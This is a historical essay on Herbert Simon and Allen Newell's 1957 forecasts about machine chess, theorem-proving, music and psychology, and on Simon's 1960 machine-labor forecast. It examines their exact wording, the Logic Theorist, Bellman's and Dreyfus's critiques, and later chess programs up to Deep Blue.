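# Simon and Newell's Forecasts of Machine Chess, Mathematics, Music, Psychology and General Labor, 1957–1965

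## The five forecasts: who made them, when, and in what words

In November 1957 Herbert A. Simon, an American political scientist who studied organizations, made four forecasts for the next ten years at a dinner meeting in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the speech with a colleague, Allen Newell. They predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value. The fourth forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In 1960 Simon, writing alone, added a fifth forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

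These forecasts are among the earliest published predictions about artificial intelligence, and later writers have often quoted them, usually as a warning against overconfidence. Many of the quotations are inexact. Some give the wrong year or the wrong authors, and at least one reprint stops halfway through a clause. Such errors matter more than usual here because whether a forecast with a time limit comes true depends on its exact wording and on when the time limit starts.

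### Simon and Newell in 1957

Simon (1916–2001) held a doctorate from the University of Chicago and had taught since 1949 at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon University, where he headed the department of industrial management. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, before he first encountered computers he had studied the limits of human rationality, or how far people's limited information and ability to calculate keep them from making ideally rational choices. He was mainly interested in people who work in organizations. He later shared the 1975 Turing Award in computing with Newell and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics.

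According to *Allen Newell*, Simon's (1997) memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Newell (1927–1992) studied physics at Stanford, tried a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, and found that pure mathematics did not suit him. He then took a job studying Air Force logistics at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica. The two met early in 1952, when Simon became a consultant to a RAND laboratory that simulated an air-defense station. In September 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratories describe a program that learned to recognize letters, and immediately decided to study human thinking by simulating it. He moved to Pittsburgh early in 1955 to work with Simon and earn a doctorate, but stayed on RAND's staff until 1961. With J. C. Shaw, a RAND programmer, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary symbolic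 logic and first ran in the summer of 1956. Simon insisted in the memoir that he had never regarded Newell as his student. They were research partners, which bears on who should be credited with the four forecasts of 1957.

### The address and its vocabulary

Simon gave the speech on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA). Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how much a factory should produce and stock. The society's journal printed the speech at the start of 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In a note, Simon and Newell explained that Simon had presented the paper but that its content was their joint work. As precedent, they cited the verse of Genesis in which the blind Isaac hears Jacob's voice but feels what he takes for Esau's hands.

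Simon spoke that evening about a gap in his listeners' discipline. In the long extracts that Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprinted in 2020, he divides practical problems into two sorts. A problem is well-structured if someone can state it explicitly and in numbers and solve it by a known, feasible method. A production schedule is a typical case, because the quantities and costs are numbers, the goal is the lowest total cost, and standard techniques find the answer.

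All other problems are ill-structured. Their variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Their goal may be vague, such as the quality of an educational system, which nobody has a formula for. Or the goal and the rules may be clear, but no practical method of calculation exists. Simon thought that most of the decisions executives face, including most of the very important ones, lay toward the ill-structured end, and that operations research had so far helped production-scheduling clerks more than vice-presidents.

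Chess is ill-structured only for the last of these reasons. Its rules are exact and checkmate is unambiguous, but no machine can follow every line of play. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) put the number of possible choices even in checkers, a much simpler game, at 10<sup>40</sup>, more than the fastest computer of the day could have examined in the supposed lifetime of the universe.

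An algorithm, as Simon used the word that evening, is a systematic procedure that reaches the solution if carried through. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens the search for a solution without guaranteeing one. A chess player who looks first at captures and checks is using a heuristic, which saves a great deal of time but occasionally causes the player to overlook the best move. Newell, Shaw and Simon later defined a heuristic as any device that contributes to a "reduction in the average search to solution", a definition Langlois (2002) quotes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Because the reduction is an average, a heuristic may still lengthen or defeat the search in a particular case. Simon and Newell had both taken the idea from the mathematician George Polya, Newell in Polya's classroom at Stanford and Simon from the book *How to Solve It* (1945).

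Simon told the banquet audience that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems with heuristics. He based his forecasts on a few such programs and on the pace of the research.

### The wording of the four ten-year forecasts

The four forecasts appear together on page 7 of the printed text, and Simon introduced them as predictions "to be realized within the next ten years". Each was therefore due by November 1967.

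The first forecast is that a digital computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it" from playing. Simon and Newell thus allowed for the chess authorities refusing to let a machine play for the title, but they did not explain how to judge the forecast in that case. It could be treated as void, or judged by whether the machine would have won had it played.

The second forecast is that a computer will "discover and prove" an "important new" mathematical theorem. Proving a statement supplied by a mathematician would not be enough, because the computer must also discover the theorem. The theorem must also be important as well as new. Simon chose such verbs carefully. Elsewhere in the speech, he pointed out that the Logic Theorist discovered proofs, whereas a simple algorithm could verify them.

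The third forecast is of music "accepted by critics" as possessing "considerable aesthetic value". "Considerable" implies more than competence, but how much more is hard to tell. Simon had mentioned earlier that a competent judge found the music of the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, aesthetically interesting, so he presumably meant the forecast to require more than he believed a machine had already achieved.

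The fourth forecast, the one most distorted in quotation, is that "most theories" in psychology will be either computer programs or "qualitative statements" that describe the characteristics of such programs. Conversable Economist ends the sentence after "qualitative statements". That makes the forecast almost empty, because nearly every psychological theory that does not consist of equations consists of qualitative statements, and most theories of 1957 would have passed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter of the *Elgar Companion to Herbert Simon*, continue the quotation to statements about characteristics, and Burck's 1964 paraphrase makes clear that the characteristics are those of programs. The full clause is still broader than the popular version, in which psychologists write their theories as code. It also covers a theorist who describes in ordinary English how a certain kind of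 program would behave and offers this as an account of how people think.

A strict reader would hold Simon and Newell to every one of these qualifying words, while a lenient reader would accept the nearest reasonable achievement even if it didn't satisfy them all.

People began to paraphrase the forecasts loosely almost at once, sometimes changing what would count as fulfilling them. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, attacked the forecasts in a letter that reached the journal in March 1958. As quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), he took the fourth to mean that most of psychology would come to depend on computers. That condition is much easier to meet, since a psychologist who uses a computer only for statistics depends on it without holding any theory in the form of a program. Burck kept the sense of the psychology forecast but dropped the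 critics and the word "considerable" from the music forecast, the word "prove" from the theorem forecast, and the exception about the rules from the chess forecast. He also reported that Simon still stood by the forecasts with three years to go.

### The machine-labor sentence and its dates

Sources disagree on the date of the fifth forecast. It is usually quoted without its context and dated 1965. For example, AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, part of an anonymous online collection of AI predictions, lists it as made in 1965 and due in 1985, and gives the source as *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. But Muehlhauser tracked down the originals of many early predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. His *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) dates the sentence to 1960 and quotes the passage around it.

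In that passage Simon begins with the word "Technologically" and a reference to his earlier argument, then forecasts that within twenty years machines would be "capable" of "any work that a man can do". His next sentence begins with "Economically" and concerns the jobs in which people would keep an advantage over machines. The popular quotation omits "Technologically" and so loses the contrast. Simon's twenty-year forecast was about technical capability, and he did not forecast that employers would have put machines into every job by then.

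The wording of the passage also shows that it came from a lecture, since Simon apologizes for not having time to present his analysis in detail. Harper published the lectures as *The new science of management decision* (1960), the third volume in a series of Ford Distinguished Lectures. In 1965 Harper & Row published Simon's 111-page *The shape of automation for men and management*, and most people seem to know the sentence from this reissue. According to the publisher's description of *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems*, the 1965 book dwelt on the long-range economic effects of automation, whether machines will manage the corporation, and the new science of management decision. A revised edition in 1977 returned to the 1960 title, so a citation by title alone can refer to either text.

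The twenty-year deadline is 1980 counting from the lectures, or 1985 counting from the reissue. 1980 is the better choice because a forecaster commits himself when he first publishes, and reprinting an essay does not ordinarily give him more time. Still, Simon did republish the lectures in 1965, and someone who bought the book that year could fairly have counted from then.

The year 1985 also appears in the title of a 1960 book to which Simon contributed, which may have added to the confusion. His essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" first appeared in Anshen and Bach (1960), *Management and corporations, 1985*, a symposium volume that marked the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school and looked 25 years ahead. In the essay, as Langlois quotes it, Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines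 for "any and all human functions in organizations". This forecast is related to the one in the lectures, but it covers only work in organizations, and its deadline is an unstated date well before 1985.

### Misdatings and misattributions

The ten-year forecasts are also sometimes misdated. The printed text carries the year 1958, which is easy to mistake for the year of the forecasts, as Acquisition Talk did when it presented the text as an introduction to the journal's 1958 volume. That date would move the deadline a few months later, into 1968. Information Philosopher's *Herbert Simon* places the chess forecast in the mid-1950s, which would make the deadline about two years too early. Burck, writing when Simon was available to correct him, counted from 1957.

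Another mistake is to date the machine-labor sentence to 1957. People who do so have probably confused it with the end of the 1957 banquet speech, where Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has. The two claims are similar in scope, but Simon set no deadline for the 1957 one, as Muehlhauser points out, so nobody can score it.

Burck and Information Philosopher both credit Simon alone with forecasts from the address, an understandable mistake, since Simon gave the speech and said "I am willing to make the following predictions". But Newell put his name to the forecasts twice within a year. Simon and Newell (1958) answered Bellman's letter jointly in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, defending "our predictions" against the charges that they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Forty years later, in an exchange of emails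 between Rapaport and Simon (1998), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, asked for the source of "your prediction" about chess, and Simon, replying with a reference, still called it "our prediction".

The opposite error occurs with the machine-labor sentence, which is sometimes credited partly to Newell. He did not write the lectures or the 1965 book, though he held a similar view. Burck reports that both men expected a program would one day enable a machine to do practically everything a human brain can do, but he gives no deadline for that expectation. The twenty-year figure is Simon's.

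| Forecast | Made by | Date made | Deadline | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Simon and Newell | 14 November 1957 | November 1967 | "unless the rules bar it" |
| Mathematical theorem | Simon and Newell | 14 November 1957 | November 1967 | "discover and prove"; "important new" |
| Music | Simon and Newell | 14 November 1957 | November 1967 | "accepted by critics"; "considerable aesthetic value" |
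| Psychological theories | Simon and Newell | 14 November 1957 | November 1967 | "most theories"; programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs |
| Machine labor | Simon | 1960; reissued 1965 | 1980 (1985 if counted from the reissue) | "Technologically"; "capable"; "any work" |

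## What the ten-year forecasts were based on

Simon based his forecasts on what a few programs could already do, for which he had evidence, and on the pace of the research. The pace was harder to judge because he had only about three years of work by a small number of people to go on, and nobody knew how much harder the next problems would be.

### The programs Simon cited

In the passages that Conversable Economist reprints, Simon calls his own assertions very strong, says he cannot give the detailed evidence in the speech, and acknowledges that successful heuristic programs are "still very few". He describes two of them, a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and the Logic Theorist.

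He then briefly listed work at other research centers. One computer designed small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. Another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several had the rudiments of chess, and the ILLIAC composed music. Some of these examples support his case less than others. A motor specification, for instance, is mostly quantities, so designing a standard motor seems closer to scheduling production than to drafting a sick-leave policy.

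The chess, theorem and music forecasts each extended an item on this list. The psychology forecast relied again on the Logic Theorist, which Simon said researchers were also using to predict how people behave when they look for proofs. But the list shows only that somebody had started on each task. It doesn't show how fast work was progressing, because for most of the tasks Simon could cite only one program, with no earlier version to compare it with.

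The forecasts were based mainly on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom's (1992) survey of Newell's research, reports that Newell's first idea after hearing Selfridge speak was a program that would learn chess. (It dates the talk to mid-November 1954, two months later than Simon does.) Newell presented a design in 1955, but the computers of the day had too little memory for a working system. Newell, Simon and Shaw then looked for something simpler. They tried geometry and settled on logic, in part because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Simon worked through the method by hand on 15 December 1955, and the program produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956. Its success was therefore weak evidence about chess,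 which the group had already put aside as too hard to start with.

### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

In the program's branch of logic, letters such as p and q stand for whole sentences, which are combined with words such as "not", "or" and "implies". A theorem is an expression that is true whatever sentences the letters stand for. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) put the problems at about the level of high-school geometry.

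The program began with the axioms of *Principia*, a store of theorems already proved, and an expression to prove. A proof is a sequence of expressions, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or the result of applying a rule to expressions higher up. The program had four rules:

- **Substitution:** put any expression in place of a variable, provided the change is made everywhere the variable occurs.
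- **Replacement:** exchange a connective for its definition. "A implies B" is defined as "not-A or B", so either form can stand for the other.
- **Detachment:** from A and "A implies B", write down B.
- **Chaining:** from "a implies b" and "b implies c", write down "a implies c".

Like the rules of chess, the rules of inference determine which steps are legal but not which are useful. The program therefore worked backward from the expression it had to prove, trying its methods in a fixed order. It first looked for a stored theorem that substitution would turn into the goal. If there was none, it ran detachment in reverse. To prove B, it looked for a theorem of the form "A implies B" and made A its new problem. After that, it tried chaining. If the goal was "A implies C" and "A implies B" was stored, it remained to prove "B implies C". If "B implies C" was stored, it remained to prove "A implies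 B". The program kept a list of these new problems and applied the same methods to them, so one theorem could lead to a large network of smaller problems.

The program used a heuristic filter to limit its work. For each expression, it counted the levels, the distinct variables and the places those variables filled, and it tried substitution only in stored theorems whose counts matched. About one theorem in ten passed the filter. Because a substitution can change these counts, the program could pass over a theorem that would have worked.

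Newell and colleagues give the proof of "p implies p" as an example. The store holds the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". The program first tries substitution, which fails because it finds no theorem similar enough to the goal. It then tries detachment, which needs something of the form "A implies (p implies p)". It gets this from the theorem "p implies (q or p)" by substituting not-p for q, which gives "p implies (not-p or p)", and then rewriting the part in brackets as "p implies p". But A is now p, so the new problem is to prove p, which is impossible because p can stand for a false sentence.

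Later in the search the program tries chaining. The goal begins with p, and so does the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. The substitution method finds that expression among the axioms, and the proof is complete:

1. p implies (p or p) (a theorem already proved)
2. (p or p) implies p (an axiom)
3. p implies p (from lines 1 and 2, by chaining)

The search worked backward and reached at least one dead end, though the finished proof runs forward and looks inevitable. Newell and Simon later insisted, in a passage that Laird and Rosenbloom quote, that discovering a proof is not a deductive process, even though the result is a deduction.

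### The test on *Principia Mathematica*

Newell and colleagues ran the program on the JOHNNIAC, a RAND computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second and held 4,096 words in its fast memory. They gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia* in order, and it stored each theorem it proved for use on later ones. It proved 38 of the 52 and stopped without a proof on the other 14. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each and most of the others took one to five minutes, but a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. Computing time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each step added to a proof.

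Newell and colleagues then varied what the program had in its store.

| Theorem | Available to the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | Axioms and the theorems it had proved earlier | Proof in about 10 seconds (one step) |
| 2.12 | Axioms only | No proof |
| 2.12 | Axioms and theorem 2.03 | Proof in 15 minutes (three steps) |
| 2.48 | Axioms and all the earlier theorems | Proof in about 45 minutes |
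| 2.48 | Axioms and theorem 2.16 | Proof in about 15 minutes |

Theorem 2.12 was easy for the Logic Theorist only when earlier theorems had brought the program within one step of it. Having more stored theorems made theorem 2.48 harder, because the program had more to try and reached more dead ends. People who learn more mathematics usually also get better at seeing which parts apply, but the Logic Theorist had only a few learning mechanisms and formed no new concepts.

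Newell and colleagues nevertheless took these results as evidence that the program resembled a person solving problems. People also do better when problems come in a helpful order, and a hint can help them solve a problem they had failed to solve before. But the comparison was only qualitative. The three men had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data on human subjects, and their own experiments with people were still in progress when they published. They knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. They answered that nobody else had specified any mechanism for such tasks except exhaustive search, which was far too slow. That is a fair reason to prefer their theory to its rivals of 1958, but a weak reason to expect most of psychology to adopt their approach within ten years.

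### From a few programs to a ten-year deadline

Simon did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. People solve ill-structured problems by heuristic search.
2. Programmers have made computers search in the same way, in a few areas.
3. Research on such programs is advancing fast, and computers will keep getting faster.
4. The range of problems that computers can handle will therefore widen quickly, until it matches the range of the human mind.

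Simon put the last of these in "a visible future", and the four forecasts are early stages on the way there.

The claim about human thinking had some support, notably from Adriaan de Groot's studies of how chess players choose their moves. According to a 1994 history by Newquist, cited in Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, most early researchers regarded their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that a few years' work would overcome. The claim about programs was supported by the Logic Theorist, which plainly did search heuristically and whose results anyone could inspect.

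The broader claim in the conclusion requires two assumptions for which Simon had no evidence in 1957. The first is that methods that work in one area carry over to others, and the second is that machines and heuristics improve enough to handle harder problems.

On the first point, the evidence was if anything discouraging. Laird and Rosenbloom note that the Logic Theorist's methods and knowledge were all specific to one kind of logic. Newell and Simon saw this and soon began work on a more general program, the General Problem Solver. In his memoir of Newell, Simon writes that after this first burst of activity Newell turned increasingly to the inflexibilities that kept such programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. That work occupied Newell for some thirty years.

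Harder problems can take far longer to solve by trying every possibility. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten choices and only one sequence of choices succeeds. A program that tries everything may have to examine 1,000 sequences to find a three-step proof, a million for six steps, and a trillion for twelve. On the very generous assumption that the JOHNNIAC could examine one sequence per operation, it would need less than a tenth of a second for three steps, about a minute for six, and two years for twelve.

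A heuristic that safely discards seven of the ten choices at every step reduces the search for the twelve-step proof to 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, sequences, which takes 35 seconds. But a proof of 24 steps still takes about seven months, because each added step triples the time. Faster computers don't change that growth rate. If speed doubled every year for the ten years of the forecasts, computers would be about a thousand times faster, but in the same time the program could find proofs only about six steps longer. In chess, where a typical position offers some thirty legal moves, the same increase in speed would let a program that examined all of them look ahead just one more move by each player.

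Simon and Newell probably knew that computing time rose steeply with the length of a proof. They and Shaw had published data from the program in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* in February 1957, nearly nine months before the banquet.

They also had a better reason for hope than their critics usually allow. By their own estimate, the main exhaustive method they could devise would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. One modest set of heuristics had made the search at least ten million times faster, equivalent to more than twenty doublings of computer speed. The estimate may overstate the program's advantage, since they also designed the method they compared it with. Still, they could reasonably hope for similar gains in chess or serious mathematics. If someone had found such heuristics for each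 task, ten years might have been enough. The main uncertainty was whether anyone would find them, and the forecasts made no allowance for it.

### Bellman's letter and the reply

Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who attacked the forecasts in March 1958, had introduced dynamic programming, which solves a long series of decisions by breaking it into smaller problems. He thus specialized in the kind of mathematics that Simon had told the audience was not enough for executives' problems.

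Bellman (1958), in *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, offered a rule to anyone who wished to be honored as a prophet in his own time and country. He called it the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." The joke is that a scientist who promises great things gets credit immediately, while any blame for being wrong comes ten years later, when few people are checking. This incentive is a good reason to be suspicious of such forecasts, but it applies equally to optimistic forecasts that come true, so it could not show that Simon and Newell were wrong.

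Simon had told the audience that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Bellman's other charge, quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was that it was irresponsible to use such terms of machines without carefully stating what they meant. Simon's text gave Bellman some grounds for this. The printed version puts "creative" and "intuitive" in quotation marks earlier in the speech, when Simon describes the search for a proof, but drops the quotation marks in his summing-up.

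In their *Reply*, Simon and Newell answered Bellman's charges one by one. They conceded nothing about their vocabulary. They wrote that they had offered no special explanation of the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". They argued that if we say a student who finds a proof has been thinking, we should say the same of a machine that finds it.

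This answers the complaint that the words had no meaning, but it also commits Simon and Newell to a demanding standard. We call a student a thinker partly because the same student can plan a journey or follow an argument about politics, while the Logic Theorist could only prove theorems in one kind of logic. This has little effect on the forecasts, because none of the four uses the words "think", "learn" or "create", and whether a machine wins the chess title by November 1967 doesn't depend on what one calls the process. Bellman would have raised a stronger objection by asking why the deadline was ten years and not forty.

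### Why Simon and Newell made the forecasts

Simon never disowned the forecasts, but he explained them in more than one way. In 1998 emails with Rapaport, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He referred Rapaport to the whole of the 1957 address for those reasons, which suggests that he still regarded the forecasts as conclusions from evidence.

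Hans Berliner, a chess expert who entered Carnegie Mellon as a graduate student in 1969 and had Simon on his thesis committee, remembered a different explanation. In a recollection reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, he says he laughed when he first came across the chess forecast, because he had read about the program behind it and knew how weak it was. When they discussed the forecast in later years, Simon always told him that science needed such predictions because they "galvanized the field" toward important goals, and he would bring up Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Berliner misremembers the occasion of the forecast, which he places in 1956 and describes as Simon's inaugural address as president of the society, but he is more likely to be right about an argument he heard repeatedly from a man he knew well.

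If Simon meant the forecasts to set goals, he had a motive to choose a short deadline, since a target forty years away would not have spurred the banquet audience to act. The setting also suggests this motive. He was urging operations researchers to take up a new kind of problem, and he closed, in the passage Acquisition Talk reprints, by telling them that they could now deal scientifically with ill-structured problems. But he cannot have intended the forecasts only as encouragement, because he and Newell defended them in print against the charge that they were incorrect, and he still stood by them in 1964. He most likely believed the forecasts and also liked the effect he expected them to have.

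Pamela McCorduck interviewed both men for *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, and became Simon's friend. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, she says that he explained the 1957 predictions to her "not entirely convincingly". She suggests that his temperament drove him to make them, describing him as sharply competitive and as feeling that a win counted only if he had come from behind. She knew him well enough for this to deserve some weight, but it is a guess about his general character and doesn't explain why he chose these four tasks or ten years.

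Newell's part is harder to separate from Simon's. McCorduck describes audacity and "thinking big" as typical of Newell and as his way of winning over colleagues, and nothing in his character suggests that he had to be talked into the forecasts. But he had been more careful in his 1955 paper on the chess machine, which Laird and Rosenbloom quote. He wrote there that only time and effort separate a good design from a working machine, which is nearly the assumption behind the ten-year deadline. He also warned that such mechanisms were so complicated that it was "impossible to predict whether they will work", a warning the forecasts left out.

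## The forecast of a computer chess champion

The chess forecast is the easiest of the five to check, because chess players keep records of their champions and have numerical ratings. No computer was world champion in November 1967, and none was close, so the forecast was false at its deadline even on a lenient reading. People still disagree about when, or whether, it later came true, and about how much weight to give its exception for rules that bar computers from competing.

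### The Newell, Shaw and Simon program

After the banquet, Simon and Newell wrote a chess program with Shaw and published a description of it in 1958. They wanted it to play somewhat as people do, by considering a few moves for good reasons. According to a 1973 account by Paul Rushton and Tony Marsland, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *NSS*, the programmers gave the machine a set of goals, such as keeping the material even or controlling the center. A preliminary routine examined the position, picked the goals that mattered in it and ranked them. Each of these goals had its own routine for proposing moves, so the program never considered most of the legal ones.

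To judge a proposed move, the program looked ahead until it reached a position that was quiet with respect to every goal. In the middle of an exchange of pieces, for instance, a material count means little because the next capture will change it, so the program followed the captures to their end before assigning a value. If a move's value passed a set threshold, the program played it. If no move did, it played the best one it had found. Simon thought people usually decide in the same way, by settling for a choice that is good enough.

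The program was slow and weak. According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, it needed more than an hour for a move. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT and the best-known early critic of artificial intelligence, collected the little evidence there was of its play. He counted five or six poor games, the last a loss in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. When Doug Stewart of *Omni* magazine asked Simon in 1994 how well the program had played, Simon answered "Not well" and added that the child was pretty bright.

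The Chessprogramming wiki also repeats a story that in 1958 the program beat a secretary who had learned the game an hour earlier. In the story the program runs on an IBM 704, but the actual program ran on the JOHNNIAC. The story may be about a program at Los Alamos that beat a beginner in 1956 on a six-by-six board.

### Greenblatt's program at the deadline

Richard Greenblatt, an MIT student, began writing the best chess program of 1967, MacHack VI, in mid-November 1966, a year before the forecast's deadline. *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967) describes it as it stood in August 1967. MacHack VI too searched selectively. Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence, explained the general approach in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). One routine selects the plausible moves from the legal ones, and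 the program follows only those, perhaps three moves ahead for each player. Greenblatt's program could also relax the selection near the start of the search, where overlooking a good move does the most harm, and examine every legal move.

Greenblatt entered the program in the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in January 1967, two months after he had started work on it. It scored half a point in five games. Its first opponent was a national master, according to CASTAC, an anthropology blog, and the half point came from a draw with a player rated 1412, according to Bill Wall's *MacHack Attack*. A report in the magazine *Chess Life*, reprinted on the blog Chess for All Ages (2017), credited the machine with a couple of pretty combinations but described it as a beginner that was very weak in the endgame. The program finished the event with a provisional rating of 1239, in class D, one of the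 lower amateur classes.

The program improved quickly. *Chess Life* gave its rating as 1338 in June and 1493 later in the year, both provisional, and it won a class D trophy at another Massachusetts tournament. Kuck (1968), reviewing Greenblatt's paper, judged the program the first to play a "creditable amateur tournament game" of chess. Greenblatt later recalled an official rating of 1523, a win against a player rated 1720 and a draw with one rated 1880. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who wrote championship chess and checkers programs, quotes him in a ChessBase history of the first computer tournament.

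The world champion at the time was Tigran Petrosian of the Soviet Union. A fair figure for his strength is 2650, since the first official international list, published in 1971, had him at 2640. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo turns a difference in rating into an expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

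Here D is the number of points by which the opponent is ahead. A player 400 points behind should score 1/11, or one point in eleven games. The table gives the formula's results for MacHack VI against Petrosian, using several estimates of the program's strength. The last column is for a 24-game match, the length of Petrosian's 1966 title defense, in which a challenger needed 12½ points to win.

| Estimate of MacHack VI's strength | Rating | Points behind Petrosian | Games needed to score one point | Expected points in 24 games |
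|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tournament, January 1967 | 1239 | 1,411 | About 3,370 | 0.01 |
| Published late in 1967 | 1493 | 1,157 | About 780 | 0.03 |
| Official rating, as Greenblatt recalled it | 1523 | 1,127 | About 660 | 0.04 |
| Best performance in a single tournament | 1820 | 830 | About 120 | 0.2 |

The formula is least reliable for rating gaps this wide, because players so far apart seldom meet. American and international ratings were also not exactly comparable. But no reasonable correction would give the program a chance. Even if it had always played as well as in its best tournament, it could have expected to score 0.2 points in a match that took 12.5 to win.

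### Dreyfus's game against the machine

Dreyfus published his paper in December 1965, almost a year before Greenblatt began. He wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", though the forecast computer championship was only two years away. He hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare the forecasts with the results. He was broadly right about the programs of the day. He could even cite Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written in 1963 that their program and its two predecessors all played mediocre chess.

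He also charged Simon with giving the impression, in a 1962 article on chess combinations, that the forecast was nearly fulfilled. Papert replied that the article reported experiments with a set of rules that human subjects could follow to find checkmates, not a chess-playing machine. The paper describing the programs' play as mediocre came out only four months later, so Simon had hardly concealed it. Papert has the better case on this charge. A fairer complaint is that Simon still stood by the ten-year deadline in 1964, after he had put his name to that description.

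Dreyfus played MacHack VI at MIT in 1967 and lost in 37 moves, according to Chessgames.com's *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Papert says that he arranged the game, but Greenblatt, in an interview excerpted on the Chessprogramming wiki, remembered that Gerald Sussman, another MIT student, had brought Dreyfus over. Papert wrote that the machine trounced Dreyfus, while Simon, who watched the game by Wall's account, called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". A newsletter for artificial-intelligence researchers printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's own sentence about amateur chess.

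Dreyfus protested that his sentence about the weakness of chess programs had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. He was right, since work on Greenblatt's program, which later beat him, had not begun when he wrote it. The loss did more damage to the argument he had based on that fact. He had taken the weakness of chess programs as a sign that digital computers were close to a limit and that significant progress would need a different kind of machine. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress. If it did, Dreyfus had misjudged where the limit lay. If it did not, because the program was neither a champion nor able to think like a human, then the limit might lie beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves.

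The game does not support the forecast, though. Greenblatt remarked that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player, and the program that beat him was still more than a thousand rating points below the champion.

### The 1997 match

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York in May 1997. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who commented on the match for the audience, was stunned. In the two-part article *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he wrote that Kasparov had prepared poorly and played without understanding the machine's weaknesses. But he also thought a computer was bound to win eventually, whether in 1997 or 2007.

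A one-point win over six games is weak evidence that the machine was the stronger player. IBM retired it afterward, so there was no rematch. Other programs soon proved stronger than the best human players. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary personal computer, beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the undisputed world champion, by four points to two. Schaeffer, writing around 2020, put the ratings of the best programs at almost 4000, more than a thousand points above any rating a person has reached. That gap is roughly the same as the one between MacHack VI and Petrosian.

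### The title and the exemption clause

No computer has ever held the world chess title. Kasparov's title was not at stake when he played Deep Blue, and it was one of two rival world titles at the time. He had broken with FIDE, the international chess federation, in 1993, and FIDE recognized Anatoly Karpov as champion.

In a mailing-list post of October 1997, Lee Daniel Crocker said he thought it was too early to say that the forecast had come true. He argued that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to Kasparov's style, and that it would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds to someone who played differently. He wrongly called Kasparov the FIDE champion, but his objection to the 1997 date is reasonable, because champions normally have to get past a variety of opponents before the title match, and Deep Blue faced only one. The objection does not apply to later programs.

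The forecast was that a computer would become champion unless "the rules bar it" from competing. In 1967 FIDE controlled the championship. A challenger had to come through regional tournaments, an interzonal tournament and a series of candidates' matches. The places went to people, mostly nominated by their national federations, and a machine had no recognized way to enter. In lower-level play, however, the United States Chess Federation rated MacHack VI's tournament games and made the program an honorary member.

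In 1997 FIDE still filled its championship with human qualifiers. The association Kasparov had helped to found was defunct, so he was largely free to choose a challenger for his own title and could in principle have agreed to play a computer for it. Neither Crocker nor Simon cites a rule that mentions computers. "Bar" is therefore a fair description of FIDE's practice, but it fits Kasparov's title less well.

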